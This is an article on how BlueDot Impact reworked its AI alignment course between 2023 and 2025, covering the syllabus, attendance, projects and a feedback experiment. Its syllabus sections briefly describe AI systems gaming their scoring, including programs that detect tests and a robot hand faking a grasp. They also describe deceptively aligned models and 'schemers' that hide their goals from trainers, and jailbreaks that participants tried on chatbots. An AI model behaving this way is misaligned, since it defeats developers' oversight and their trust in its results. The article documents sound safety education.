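# How BlueDot Impact revised the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, 2023 to 2025

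## The course BlueDot took over and its change of name

AI Safety Fundamentals was a free online course in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Each week, participants read papers and essays and discussed them in small groups. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, compiled the original curriculum, and organisers at Effective Altruism Cambridge ran the early rounds. (Effective altruism is a movement to work out, with evidence, how to do the most good.) In 2022, members of that team founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, to run the course. Over the next three years, BlueDot renamed the course, rewrote its syllabus, rebuilt its final project and, in 2025, replaced it with several shorter courses.

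The course became a common way into AI safety. BlueDot Impact reported that over 10,000 people had taken its courses by 2026, though that total includes courses on AI governance and biosecurity. Most of the evidence on how well the revisions worked also comes from BlueDot, so it matters which round of the course a figure describes and which people it counts.

### What the course taught, and how

In *What is AI Alignment?*, BlueDot's Adam Jones describes alignment as getting AI systems to "try to do what their creators intend them to do." By this description, a system that tries to do the intended task and fails is incompetent but not misaligned. A misaligned system is trying to do something else, and may do it very competently.

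Misalignment is possible because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing goals into them by hand. During training, the system produces some behaviour, a scoring rule rates it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the developers want working computer programs and score each program by whether it passes a set of tests. Good programs will score well, but so will programs that detect the tests and print the expected answers. Even with a flawless scoring rule, the system could learn the wrong goal, because several different goals can produce the same behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards.

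The course's original name, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), refers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In a follow-on curriculum, Ngo warned readers that alignment researchers were trying to shape the goals of systems that did not exist yet, so their work was more speculative than most research. He also told readers not to assume that the field agreed on which directions were useful. For the main course, he set the modest aim of a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and some key research directions for solving it.

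According to BlueDot Impact, the organisers' objectives in 2022 were to teach people about alignment, motivate them to work on it and help them find opportunities to do so. The course was therefore partly a recruitment programme, which explains why BlueDot later judged it by participants' careers rather than by anything like an exam.

The course ran in rounds. At the start of each round, the organisers sorted participants into cohorts of about five to eight people with similar experience of machine learning and similar knowledge of AI safety. Each week's session consisted of readings and exercises, followed by a group discussion. Participants did the core readings on their own, typically for a couple of hours, and then joined a video call of about an hour and a half. A facilitator who knew the field led the call, ran the activities and answered questions, but did not lecture.

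BlueDot Impact gives several reasons for teaching in cohorts. Participants can clear up confusions, argue about the readings and get to know others who care about the subject. They also find it harder to skip the reading when a handful of people expect to discuss it with them. This learning phase lasted seven or eight weeks and was followed by a project phase of about four weeks, in which each participant made something of their own.

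The format was easy to copy because the readings were public and a university group needed only a facilitator and a room. In its report on 2023, BlueDot estimated that over 100 local groups were using its curricula. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes an adaptation that drew more than 230 applicants and enrolled about 130 of them in 13 weekly reading groups. About 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Some groups dropped the homework, and a guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports such groups, pointed them to a version in which participants do all the reading during a two-hour session.

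### From Cambridge to BlueDot Impact

The course grew out of a reading group in Cambridge, where people interested in AI safety met in 2020 to discuss papers. Newcomers could not follow the discussions and stopped coming, and the regulars kept explaining the same basic ideas, so Ngo offered to put together a structured introduction. A few leaders of AI safety groups elsewhere tried it in early 2021. That summer the organisers opened it to online applicants and accepted 168 participants.

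In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Jamie Bernardi (2023) recalls taking on the AI course in 2021, after leaving his job as a machine learning engineer to do independent safety research. He planned to continue the research alongside the course, but demand for the course grew so sharply that it displaced the research. He, Will Saunter and Dewi Erwan founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022), an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, introduces Erwan as the former executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge.

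The team said BlueDot Impact was a separate organisation because it wanted to focus solely on the courses. It had also been running a course on alternative proteins.

The first alignment round under the new organisation ran from February to April 2023 and looked much like earlier rounds. BlueDot Impact advertised eight weeks of reading and online discussion followed by a four-week project, at around four hours a week, so that people could take it alongside a job or degree. The team was the same, and Ngo, by then at OpenAI, still designed the content. BlueDot most wanted applicants well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of computer science, maths or physics, though it expected a quarter to a half of the participants to come from other backgrounds.

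BlueDot had consulted teaching experts on how to make the discussions more engaging, but its systems for running the course were still basic. At the start of 2023 the curriculum was on a static web page. The team could not tell who had done the readings, its attendance records were patchy, and moving one participant to another cohort took a staff member five to ten minutes. BlueDot later called the projects in this round unstructured and unhelpful.

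### What happened to the people from 2022

The best baseline for the older course is a study that BlueDot published in May 2024 about the round that began in January 2022, before BlueDot existed. The organisers received 450 applications for that round and made 342 offers. The round cost roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 in total if every offer counts as a student.

BlueDot Impact first estimated how many of the 342 were already working on AI safety when they got in. It used their application forms, which included a CV or LinkedIn profile, their experience in the field and their career plans, and arrived at 18 people, or 5%. To find out where they had ended up, it searched for each person online, looking for work motivated by AI safety, and sent alumni a survey in January 2024. This time it counted 123 people working on AI safety more or less full-time. (BlueDot gives this as 37%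 of 342. It is 36%.)

The number rose by 105, but BlueDot does not credit the course with all 105 careers. It checked those people's applications and found that 85 had already said they wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career and either intended to do something else or had no plans. BlueDot compared these 20 people's earlier plans with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most of them would not be in the field without the course. By the end of the same study, BlueDot counts all 20, so the figure is better read as the top of its estimate than as the middle.

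The gap between 105 and 20 is what one would expect from a course that attracts people already heading into AI safety. Someone who wanted an AI safety job in January 2022 and had one two years later might well have got it anyway. BlueDot claims that the course helped the other 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them. That could matter a lot, since even a few months each would add up across 85 people, but the evidence is what alumni wrote in the survey, and BlueDot doesn't estimate the time saved.

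It is harder to say how accurate the 20 is, and it could be too high or too low. Some of the 20 might have entered AI safety without the course, since they were interested enough to apply for two months of study even though they had no plans for a career in the field. The field also changed a great deal in those two years. Bernardi admits that he had expected AI safety to stay niche well into the 2020s, until ChatGPT and faster progress than he expected brought it worldwide attention. But applicants have a reason to sound committed, so some of the 85 may have been less decided than they claimed. If so, the course did more for them than BlueDot's method can detect.

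BlueDot reports no comparison group, though one would have helped. The obvious choice is the 108 applicants who received no offer, but if the organisers picked the more promising people, even that comparison would overstate the course's effect. BlueDot also could not compare people who finished with people who dropped out early, because in 2022 the organisers relied on facilitators to report attendance through a form that most of them ignored. The denominator of 342 is therefore the number of offers made, and nobody knows how many of those people completed the course.

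Still, the result is respectable. By BlueDot's own figures, the round cost about £7,500 for each of the 20 careers it changed, ignoring any benefit to the other 85 people. If it really changed only 10, the cost would be about £15,000 each, which is not much to bring someone into a new field.

None of this shows whether the later revisions worked, because the people in the study took an earlier version of the course. Its curriculum was a fixed list of resources, and its discussion plans were a few open-ended prompts. By the time BlueDot counted their jobs, it had changed nearly everything around those readings. Participants now did exercises before each session, ticked off readings on BlueDot's own platform and joined calls through a login that recorded their attendance. In 2022 the organisers had sent last-minute messages around their network to find enough facilitators, but by 2024 BlueDot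 was hiring Teaching Fellows, who each led five to ten groups and had to pass a mock discussion first. BlueDot argues in the study that its courses are now better and so expects them to have more impact. The expectation is reasonable, but testing it would require the same count of careers for a later round.

### From "AGI" to "AI"

In June 2023 BlueDot renamed AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) to AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF). *Announcement* (peterhartree, Jamie B and colleagues, 2023), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 9 June, already used the new name. It reported that most of the core readings for the alignment course, the governance course and the more advanced Alignment 201 were now available as audio. The alignment course kept Ngo's curriculum when the name changed.

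On 14 June, a reader asked for the reasoning behind the rebrand. Bernardi replied the same day that BlueDot aimed to release a short post about it by the end of the week. In its call for applications to the July governance course, also published that month, BlueDot mentioned the new name and said that it would explain its reasons in a post within a week and respond to any discussion of the rebrand there.

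That post does not turn up in searches, and the blog list on BlueDot Impact's website goes back only to March 2024. The motive for the change is not on record. BlueDot may have published its reasons somewhere that has since disappeared, or it may never have written them down.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's guide for local groups was still using the old name in October 2023. BlueDot Impact eventually stopped using the new name, AI Safety Fundamentals, and folded that website into its main one, but students at MIT were still running an eight-week reading group under that name in the summer of 2026. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets out the group's week-by-week curriculum, which requires no work outside the meetings.

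## How the syllabus was rewritten

BlueDot Impact taught Ngo's curriculum in the round that began in February 2023, then ran no alignment round for a year. When the course returned in March 2024, nearly every session had changed, and BlueDot revised the sessions again for June. In the table below, the 2023 sessions come from BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)* (2023), an archived copy of the old syllabus. The March 2024 sessions come from BlueDot's *Template Session Plan*, the script facilitators followed in that round. The June sessions come from the last full version of the course on BlueDot's website.

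| Week | February 2023 | March 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Introduction to machine learning | Introduction to machine learning | – |
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence | AI and the years ahead | AI and the years ahead |
| 2 | Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence | What is AI safety? | What is AI alignment? |
| 3 | Goal misgeneralisation | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback | Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback |
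| 4 | Task decomposition for scalable oversight | Scalable oversight | Scalable oversight |
| 5 | Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight | Mechanistic interpretability | Robustness, unlearning and control |
| 6 | Interpretability | Technical governance approaches | Mechanistic interpretability |
| 7 | Governance or agent foundations | Contributing to AI alignment | Technical governance approaches |
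| 8 | Careers and projects | (project phase begins) | Contributing to AI safety |

The archive lists governance and agent foundations as separate numbered units, but each cohort picked one of the two. *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* was written by a facilitator who preferred governance and was outvoted.

### What participants studied in 2023

The 2023 participants spent the first week on artificial general intelligence and the next two on ways that training could go wrong. Week 2 covered reward misspecification, where the scoring rule is flawed, and reward hacking, where a system exploits those flaws. One reading described a robot hand judged by people watching through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

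Participants also read about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt the same strategies, such as gaining resources, because these strategies help with almost any goal. BlueDot Impact's *Reward misspecification and instrumental convergence* describes this idea as a bridge between today's narrow failures and the possibility that AI could disempower humanity.

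Week 3 was about goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal despite a flawless scoring rule. BlueDot Impact's *Goal misgeneralisation* paired experiments on this with a thought experiment about deceptive alignment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. He imagines a network that has acquired the wrong goal and behaves well during training because this keeps the goal from being trained away, a reason that no longer applies after release.

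The next two weeks covered scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. One proposal was iterated amplification, which a participant's notes, *Key Concepts in AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, describe. People first train an AI on small pieces of a task. They then break slightly larger tasks into pieces the AI can handle, combine its answers, and use the results to train it to do the larger tasks directly. By repeating this, they should eventually be able to train the AI to do tasks that no person could do or check as a whole.

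In debate, another proposal, two AIs argue and a human picks the winner. A third, adversarial training, involves searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and training it on them. According to BlueDot Impact's *Adversarial techniques for scalable oversight*, debate works only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, and adversarial training works only if the search can produce realistic inputs even for complicated real-world tasks.

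Week 6 covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. The last choice was between AI governance and agent foundations, which is theoretical work on how powerful agents would reason and act. The agent foundations readings covered logical decision theory and how an agent could work when it is part of the world it reasons about.

### What replaced it in March 2024

The new course began with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Session 2 covered much of what had taken two weeks in the old course. Facilitators taught alignment failures under two headings, outer misalignment (flawed scoring rules) and inner misalignment (wrongly learned goals), and participants sorted real cases into these two categories.

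The course used the time this saved to teach reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that made chatbots usable. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The developers then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Participants also studied constitutional AI, a variant from the AI company Anthropic in which the model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and an AI then does much of the comparing instead of people.

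In 2023 the course had taught RLHF as a proposed remedy in the week on reward misspecification. The revised course gave it a session of its own, which covered its known defects. Participants discussed why a chatbot might flatter its user, invent facts or comply with a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets around its safeguards. Then they tried to produce these failures in ChatGPT or another live model.

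The revised course spent one week on scalable oversight instead of two, and narrowed interpretability to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's workings. The basic unit is a feature, such as a detector for dogs' heads, and connected features form circuits. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, which is called superposition, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Participants browsed features that Anthropic's researchers had separated out using dictionary learning, and looked for any the researchers might have misinterpreted.

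In the technical governance session, cohorts voted on whether measures such as tracking AI chips by treaty would reduce risk. The last session covered participants' project and career plans.

The readings changed in the same way. In the last version of the course, Constitutional AI and a long paper on the open problems of RLHF were core readings, while two of the original RLHF papers had become optional, according to BlueDot Impact's *Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback*. Jones's *What is AI Alignment?* was the first core reading for session 2. Three texts that were core in 2023 had become optional in that session: the introductions to specification gaming (exploiting the letter of an objective) and goal misgeneralisation, and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes how misaligned AI could lead to catastrophe.

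Most participants skipped the optional resources. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) found that few of the further resources had more than 20 readers, though some people may have read them without ticking them off.

BlueDot shifted the balance of the course from failures towards techniques, although three weeks of the 2023 version already covered techniques, some of which researchers had tried on language models. It dropped agent foundations, spent one week less on failures, and gave a larger share of the course to methods that companies apply to the models they release. *Zoom In*, an introduction to circuits, stayed in the core throughout. One clear gain was that participants could test much more of what they read. For example, they could use a browser to check whether a chatbot flatters its users, whereas nobody in 2023 could check for deceptive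 alignment that way.

### How BlueDot tested the new sessions

BlueDot tried out the session plans with some groups, which it called lead cohorts. Staff reviewed recordings of their discussions and changed the plans as the round went on. In one activity, participants voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and then argued about their differences. The lead cohorts agreed too much, so BlueDot tested other statements during the week. It also found that asking how to improve a proposal led to better discussions than asking what was wrong with it.

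The March round opened with a role-play in which only the cohort knows that a secretive company will release a powerful AI in 24 hours. Halfway through, the facilitator announces that North Korea has stolen the model. Some participants found this unrealistic, and BlueDot edited the scenario. In the favourite activity, each participant researched a different topic before the session and taught it to a partner, who then had to explain it to the group from memory. This worked badly when people had done too little research, but participants said that knowing they would have to teach made them do the research.

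BlueDot relied on ratings out of five to judge the readings. Jones reports that the core resources averaged 4.35 in March 2024, across 6,118 ratings, and that 91% of the resources averaged above 4. Videos were rated higher than text. The lowest-rated resources, at 3.7, were an article about the chip maker Nvidia and an introduction to mechanistic interpretability. BlueDot removed the article and put out a call for replacements for the introduction.

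These ratings are useful for finding the weakest item on a list, but much less useful for judging whether the syllabus was good. The 6,118 figure counts ratings, not people, so someone who rated every reading has far more influence on the results than someone who left in week 2. Jones also noticed that the very low ratings, of which there were few, came about equally from people who found a text too easy and people who found it too hard. He took this as a sign that the level was right, but it could equally mean that the participants were too mixed for any one level to suit them.

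BlueDot sent the end-of-course survey to everyone it had accepted, including those who dropped out. When asked what they found most valuable, 63% of respondents mentioned the resources and exercises and 50% the group discussions. The most common complaint, from 16%, was that the course website was slow or lost their work.

### The changes of June and October 2024

For June, BlueDot Impact dropped "week 0", the introduction to machine learning, and moved its essential parts into week 1. Participants were supposed to do week 0 in the same week as an icebreaker call on a different topic, and they kept confusing the two.

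BlueDot also added a session on robustness, unlearning and control. Robustness means withstanding inputs designed to make a model misbehave, and unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training. Both were active research areas that the March course had left out. AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to subvert them, had been in the governance session, where it fit poorly. Another reason BlueDot gave was that most of its courses had eight sessions and this one had seven.

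After the June round, BlueDot considered dropping control again, since nothing later in the course built on it and there were few good resources. It apparently decided against this. BlueDot Impact's *Robustness unlearning and control*, from the last version of the course, still has a control paper among the core readings.

For October, BlueDot concentrated on session 2, the only one in June whose readings averaged 4 or less. The order of the sessions probably stayed the same, though the sources conflict. In a December 2024 post about the October round, which Longterm Wiki's *Not Covered* summarises and partly reproduces, Jones places mechanistic interpretability in session 5. It was session 5 in March, but session 6 in June and in the last version online. Jones describes the October course as eight weeks long, which suggests that it kept the session added in June, so "session 5" seems to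 be left over from March.

The post is mainly about three subjects that the October course left out. Developmental interpretability examines how a network's structure changes during training, while mechanistic interpretability studies the network as it is. Shard theory holds that a trained system is better understood as a set of drives activated by different situations than as a pursuer of one goal. The third subject, agent foundations, had been missing since the March rewrite. Jones explained that an eight-week, part-time course can't cover everything, and he gave readers a few links for each subject.

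### Attendance and what people remembered

In March 2024, 74% of participants attended the last session of the learning phase, compared with 44% in the February 2023 round. The 44% is Jones's best estimate, because BlueDot's 2023 records were poor, but error probably doesn't explain the whole 30-point gap.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new syllabus, because BlueDot had also changed its platform, its exercises and the way it found facilitators. The figure at the same stage of its pandemics course, which began in October 2023, was 62%. That course had a different subject and different participants, but the result suggests that much of the improvement came from BlueDot learning how to run courses better. Jones also compares the 74% with completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses. The comparison is favourable to BlueDot because its participants had to apply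 and met in groups each week.

The attendance figure for June was 67%. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) gives the March figure as 71% rather than the earlier 74%, without explaining the change. The 71% can't refer to session 8 of the March course, the first project session, because only 54% attended it. BlueDot may have corrected its records or counted participants differently. Attendance fell by either four or seven points, depending on which March figure is used.

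Jones thought the extra week had probably caused the fall. But in July he had argued that one session more or less hardly mattered, because attendance in March had slipped only from 75% to 74% between sessions 6 and 7. If an extra week lowers attendance by one point, the new session explains only a small part of the fall. The June participants may have been a little less committed, or the difference may have been chance.

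The best evidence of what participants learned comes from interviews in which BlueDot Impact asked June participants to explain RLHF about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most gave an accurate outline, explaining that people rate a model's answers, that the model learns to produce more of what they like, and that this can go wrong because people like answers that flatter them or merely look right. Few could describe the steps in between, such as training a second model to predict people's preferences.

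That result is fair for a course meant to give an overview, but weak for future researchers. The result for the whole intake was probably worse, because everyone BlueDot interviewed had completed the learning phase. BlueDot also invited several people who had dropped out, but none of them replied.

### Criticisms and BlueDot's replies

Before the rewrite, some participants already wanted more material on whether AI really threatens human survival. In Clifford's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one person had hoped for arguments for and against the threat but found few, and another wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk. The commenters mention the week on adversarial techniques and GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so they are almost certainly describing the February 2023 round. One of them also worried that some of the approaches seemed outdated, which the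 2024 syllabus partly fixed.

After the rewrite, people still disagreed about which risks the course should emphasize. In June 2024, facilitators said the course might not make its focus on catastrophe clear enough. BlueDot Impact agreed, attributed the problem to session 2, and promised to change that session for October. In interviews, some participants said the course dwelt too much on near-term risks, while an equal number said it dwelt too much on long-term risks, which sounded to them like science fiction. By strengthening the material on catastrophe, BlueDot in effect sided with the participants who wanted less focus on near-term risks.

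A blog review, *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course*, gives one participant's reaction to the revised session. It must date from October 2024 or later, because it discusses an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published that month. The reviewer, who had a background in machine learning research, found Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* overdramatic at first and then all too realistic. The reviewer thought Ajeya Cotra's "schemers", models that pretend to behave well in order to pursue their own goals, seemed unrealistic and too human, and suggested a more sober text or a list of supporting papers. The reviewer's cohort also could not agree on whether a seemingly simple example was inner or outer misalignment. People interviewed in June had found that distinction confusing too, so the revision apparently did not resolve the confusion.

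One June facilitator made the deeper objection that the techniques on the course did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. Whether this is right depends on whether methods that work on today's models will still work on much more capable ones. BlueDot recorded the objection in its review of the round but did not answer it. Jones came closer to an answer in his December post, where he acknowledged that the course was mostly about "fairly empirical research agendas" for today's kind of AI, and that future systems might be built differently.

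The interviewees also disagreed about how much theory to include. Some wanted less theory and more experimental work, while one wanted a week on agent foundations and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn. BlueDot kept its focus on experimental work and left theory to the links in Jones's post. That is defensible for a first course, particularly as the core readings included criticism of the techniques. BlueDot Impact's *Mechanistic interpretability*, for instance, lists the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. However, few participants opened optional readings, so few are likely to have followed the links.

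In the June round, the mechanistic interpretability readings had the highest ratings of any session, but people also complained about this session most in the end-of-course survey, usually because the readings were too hard. Several participants asked BlueDot to spread it over two weeks. BlueDot named the session's difficulty as something to improve and had already added optional technical exercises. The last version of the course still covers the subject in one week, though its core reading list includes a popular explainer of Anthropic's dictionary-learning research.

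The difficulty of the material also made the course take more time than advertised. Participants in March and June said the readings took longer than BlueDot had estimated. BlueDot cut some core texts and promised to revise the estimates, yet the same blogger reports in *Blue Dot AI Alignment Course* needing much longer than the two to three hours a week BlueDot suggested.

BlueDot refused to act on complaints about the course's emphasis on careers, which appeared in about 1% of the March survey responses. One participant called the final sessions "out of touch" with what had until then been an educational course. Jones replied that learning about careers in AI safety counts as education, and that BlueDot had no plans to stop steering people towards technical research.

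## How the project phase was built and tested

Only 17% of participants in the February 2023 round submitted a project. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, which advertised that round, described the project as a chance for participants to pull together their views on the field, think about putting them into practice, or start learning useful skills. This description gave participants little idea of what to produce, and their projects tended to focus on career planning.

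BlueDot later put the poor results down partly to inexperience. Earlier rounds had also included projects, although BlueDot called this the first round to have them and wrote that earlier participants had done only the learning phase. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* advertised the January 2022 round with a final project that participants would present at the last session. In his 2022 curriculum, Ngo gave them four weeks for the project and asked for at least ten hours of work. He suggested about a dozen projects, such as training a small neural network, summarising a reading, looking for new properties of a language model or writing a career plan. Participants could present unfinished work, and publishing it was optional. The 2023 projects therefore continued a loose format that the organisers had used since 2021.

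BlueDot developed a replacement on two other courses. *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes on the governance course that began in August 2023, lists readings for a project track on field-building (growing a research field). BlueDot thought the governance course produced many more good projects, and it published some of them. In the pandemics course that began in October, 25% of participants submitted a project, and BlueDot was pleased with the quality and the amount of collaboration.

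### Research projects and new cohorts in March 2024

When the alignment course returned in March 2024, BlueDot asked participants to do research or build something instead of planning their careers. The reason, according to *How to do an excellent AI alignment project* (Jones, 2024), is that "skill transfer is hard", so someone who spends a month planning a research career mostly gets practice at planning.

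Participants brought an idea to session 7, where their cohort helped them improve it. They ran quick tests to see whether it could work, then spent at least four hours a week on it for four weeks, with a short weekly call. At the end they were supposed to publish something, such as a blog post, a video or a piece of software.

Jones's main advice was to start small. Some earlier participants had spent most of their time planning, so he told everyone to choose a single deliverable and get a minimal version working early. One of his examples was a project on weak-to-strong generalisation, which studies whether a strong model can learn well from a weaker model's answers. He recommended starting with one small model, one large model and one task, and adding more models or tasks only once that worked.

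BlueDot also offered prizes, though the amounts were odd for a course aimed at technical researchers. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment project prize categories* listed £200 for the best project for founding or influencing an organisation, but only £100 for the best interpretability project. By the October round, BlueDot had dropped the organisation category, and *October 2024 AI Alignment project prize categories* (Jones, 2024) listed £200 for the best technical research.

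BlueDot's biggest mistake in March was moving participants into new cohorts for the project phase, in the hope that people with similar projects would give each other better help. Attendance fell from 74% at the last learning session to 54% at the first project session and 39% at the last. Only 36% of participants submitted a project, although that was still about twice the 2023 figure.

Participants had spent weeks getting to know one group and now had to join a group of strangers, often at a different time. Several facilitators told Jones that reshuffling the cohorts was a mistake, and one described the new ones as "much less engaged". It also made a lot of work for BlueDot, which had to find new meeting times and move people by hand when the times did not suit them.

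Attendance on the pandemics course fell from 62% at the last learning session to 35% at the last project session. The new cohorts were probably only part of the cause, since some drop is expected when a course moves from discussion to independent work. Attendance understates how many people were still working, because some met their facilitator alone or skipped calls to work on their projects.

*Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) describes other mistakes BlueDot made. Participants were asking about the projects before BlueDot had properly planned them, and it had no examples from earlier alignment rounds to show them. The software that removed people who missed two sessions in a row also had a bug, so it removed some people who should have stayed and sent confusing emails telling participants that they were off the course.

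### The June 2024 changes and their results

In June, BlueDot kept each cohort together for the whole course. It had tried this on its April governance course, where early results suggested that more people continued to the project phase.

The project phase now lasted five weeks and gave participants more structure. They used one template to propose a project and another to write it up. Each week they set a goal and reported on their progress, and they reviewed each other's work. The question BlueDot heard most often about projects was whether it had any good examples, and participants could now look at the best ones from March.

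BlueDot's staff, its contacts and some of its facilitators judged the projects in March. For June, BlueDot advertised for judges, tested applicants by having them assess a project, and gave those it selected a scoring guide.

| Round | Participants who submitted a project | Submissions judged high quality | Participants who submitted a high-quality project |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 17% | no figure | no figure |
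| March 2024 | 36% | 42% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 50% | 56% | 28% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. In March, 42% of 36% is 15%, and in June, 56% of 50% is 28%. So the share of participants who produced a high-quality project nearly doubled between the two rounds.

Some of the earlier rise in submissions came from more people staying on the course until the projects began. To adjust roughly for this, we can divide the share who submitted a project by the share who attended the last learning session, which gives 39% for February 2023, 49% for March 2024 and 75% for June. Most of the improvement between 2023 and March therefore came from better attendance in the learning phase. In June, slightly fewer people reached the projects, but a much larger share of them submitted one, which is fairly good evidence that BlueDot had improved the project phase itself.

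Everyone in June got the stable cohorts, templates, weekly goals, peer review and examples, so the improvement is not evidence that any particular change worked. BlueDot had also fixed the bug that removed active participants, and the June participants were different people, who may have been keener on doing a project.

The quality figures are harder to trust than the submission figures because BlueDot changed the judges between rounds. More generous judges could explain both the rise in the share of high-quality projects from 42% to 56% and the rise from 15% to 28%, even if the projects were no better. BlueDot could have checked this by asking the June judges to mark some March projects, but Jones does not report that it did.

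Many participants told BlueDot that the main benefit of the project sessions was accountability, including having to set a goal for the week. Jones thought the proposal template had helped participants choose better research ideas, though he described the improvement for most of them as going from "poor" to "okay". The write-ups were only slightly clearer than in March, despite their new template.

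Participants still had complaints. Some thought that 20 hours was too little for a substantial project and that several of BlueDot's suggested projects would take a beginner longer. People who ran into technical problems wanted more engineering help. Some found their cohort's feedback less useful because other members were working in different areas. BlueDot had reshuffled the March cohorts to avoid this last problem, but on these figures it was the smaller one.

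### The randomised test of staff feedback

BlueDot tested one part of the June project phase separately. Its staff had time to review only about half of the project proposals, and they chose that half at random to find out whether their written feedback was worth the time it took.

BlueDot Impact used randomly generated ID numbers to divide the proposals submitted before 29 August 2024 into two groups. Staff gave feedback on 41 proposals and none on the other 40. They left out one further proposal because its author had asked for feedback before staff assigned it to a group. The staff feedback consisted of comments throughout the planning document and an overall comment on how to narrow the project or make it more novel or useful. Everyone in both groups still got feedback from their cohort and facilitator.

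Judges then scored the finished projects from 1 to 5 on communication, relevance and research quality. Research quality counted double, so the maximum total was 20.

| Result | With staff feedback (41 proposals) | Without staff feedback (40 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted a project | 78% | 85% |
| High-quality projects | 49% | 60% |
| Average communication score | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Average relevance score | 3.1 | 3.1 |
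| Average research quality score | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Average total score | 12.5 | 12.7 |

The group with feedback did slightly worse on most measures and better only on communication. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they could easily be due to chance.

BlueDot describes the high-quality figures as shares of submitted projects, but the 78% corresponds to 32 submissions, and no whole number of projects out of 32 rounds to 49%. The figures look like shares of all the proposals, since 20 out of 41 is 49% and 24 out of 40 is 60%. If so, about 63% of submitted projects were high-quality with feedback and 71% without it. The group with feedback had the lower share on either reading, but the gap is small enough to be chance.

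The difference in submission rates is 32/41 − 34/40, or about −7 percentage points. The standard error, a measure of how much this difference would vary by chance, is about 8.6 points, so an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −24 to +10 points (−7 ± 1.96 × 8.6). The results are compatible with feedback having discouraged many people from submitting, or having helped one extra person in ten to submit.

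A benefit of that size would matter, but the test was too small to detect it reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 90%, BlueDot would have needed about 200 proposals in each group, roughly five times as many as it had.

BlueDot concluded that it should either stop giving this feedback or change it substantially. That seems right even though the test was small, because the feedback took a lot of staff time and the best estimate of its effect was slightly below zero, where BlueDot had expected at least a small benefit. But the test measured the effect of adding staff comments to the feedback participants already had, so it does not show that beginners can do without feedback altogether.

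The test also suggests that the feedback came too late to help most of the people who didn't finish. About 66 of the 81 proposals (81%) led to a submitted project, while 50% of participants in the whole round submitted one. Most of those who never submitted a project must therefore have dropped out or failed to write a proposal before the feedback began.

BlueDot suggested three explanations for the result but had not tested any of them. One was that participants already got good feedback from their cohorts and facilitators. That may be true of some, but others had complained that their peers lacked the expertise or time to help. Another was that negative comments at the start discouraged people. The lower submission rate is consistent with this, but it is weak evidence because the difference could be due to chance.

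The remaining explanation is more convincing. The staff commented mainly on ideas, but BlueDot thought that a beginner's success depended more on carrying the idea out, which takes time and existing skills. Comments on a proposal do little to help with coding problems that come up weeks later. Participants had made a similar point when they asked for more hours and more help with engineering.

### The Technical AI Safety Project Sprint

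The project phase changed little in the October 2024 round. Participants stayed in their cohorts, and BlueDot Impact's *Alignment project guidance* now included the judging criteria and links to earlier projects. After BlueDot replaced the alignment course in 2025, the projects became a separate free course, the Technical AI Safety Project Sprint.

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes a course for software engineers, early-career researchers and graduates of the new Technical AI Safety course. Graduates of that course have priority, but others can apply if they know the material. Applicants should be comfortable writing code, since the mentors help them choose and refine a project but do not teach programming. People who don't code can do a written project instead.

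Participants spend 25 hours on a project. Each week they discuss their progress for an hour with about eight others and an AI safety expert, who can also help when an approach isn't working. This support is closer to what the June 2024 participants had asked for than comments on a proposal are, but BlueDot's test doesn't show whether it works. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint May 2026*, an events listing from Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, gives five weeks as the length of one round, which comes to about five hours a week.

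BlueDot expects everyone to publish a blog post and a thread on X. It steers people towards extending a paper or improving research software, which is easier to finish in 25 hours than an entirely new study. Past participants have reproduced findings from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research.

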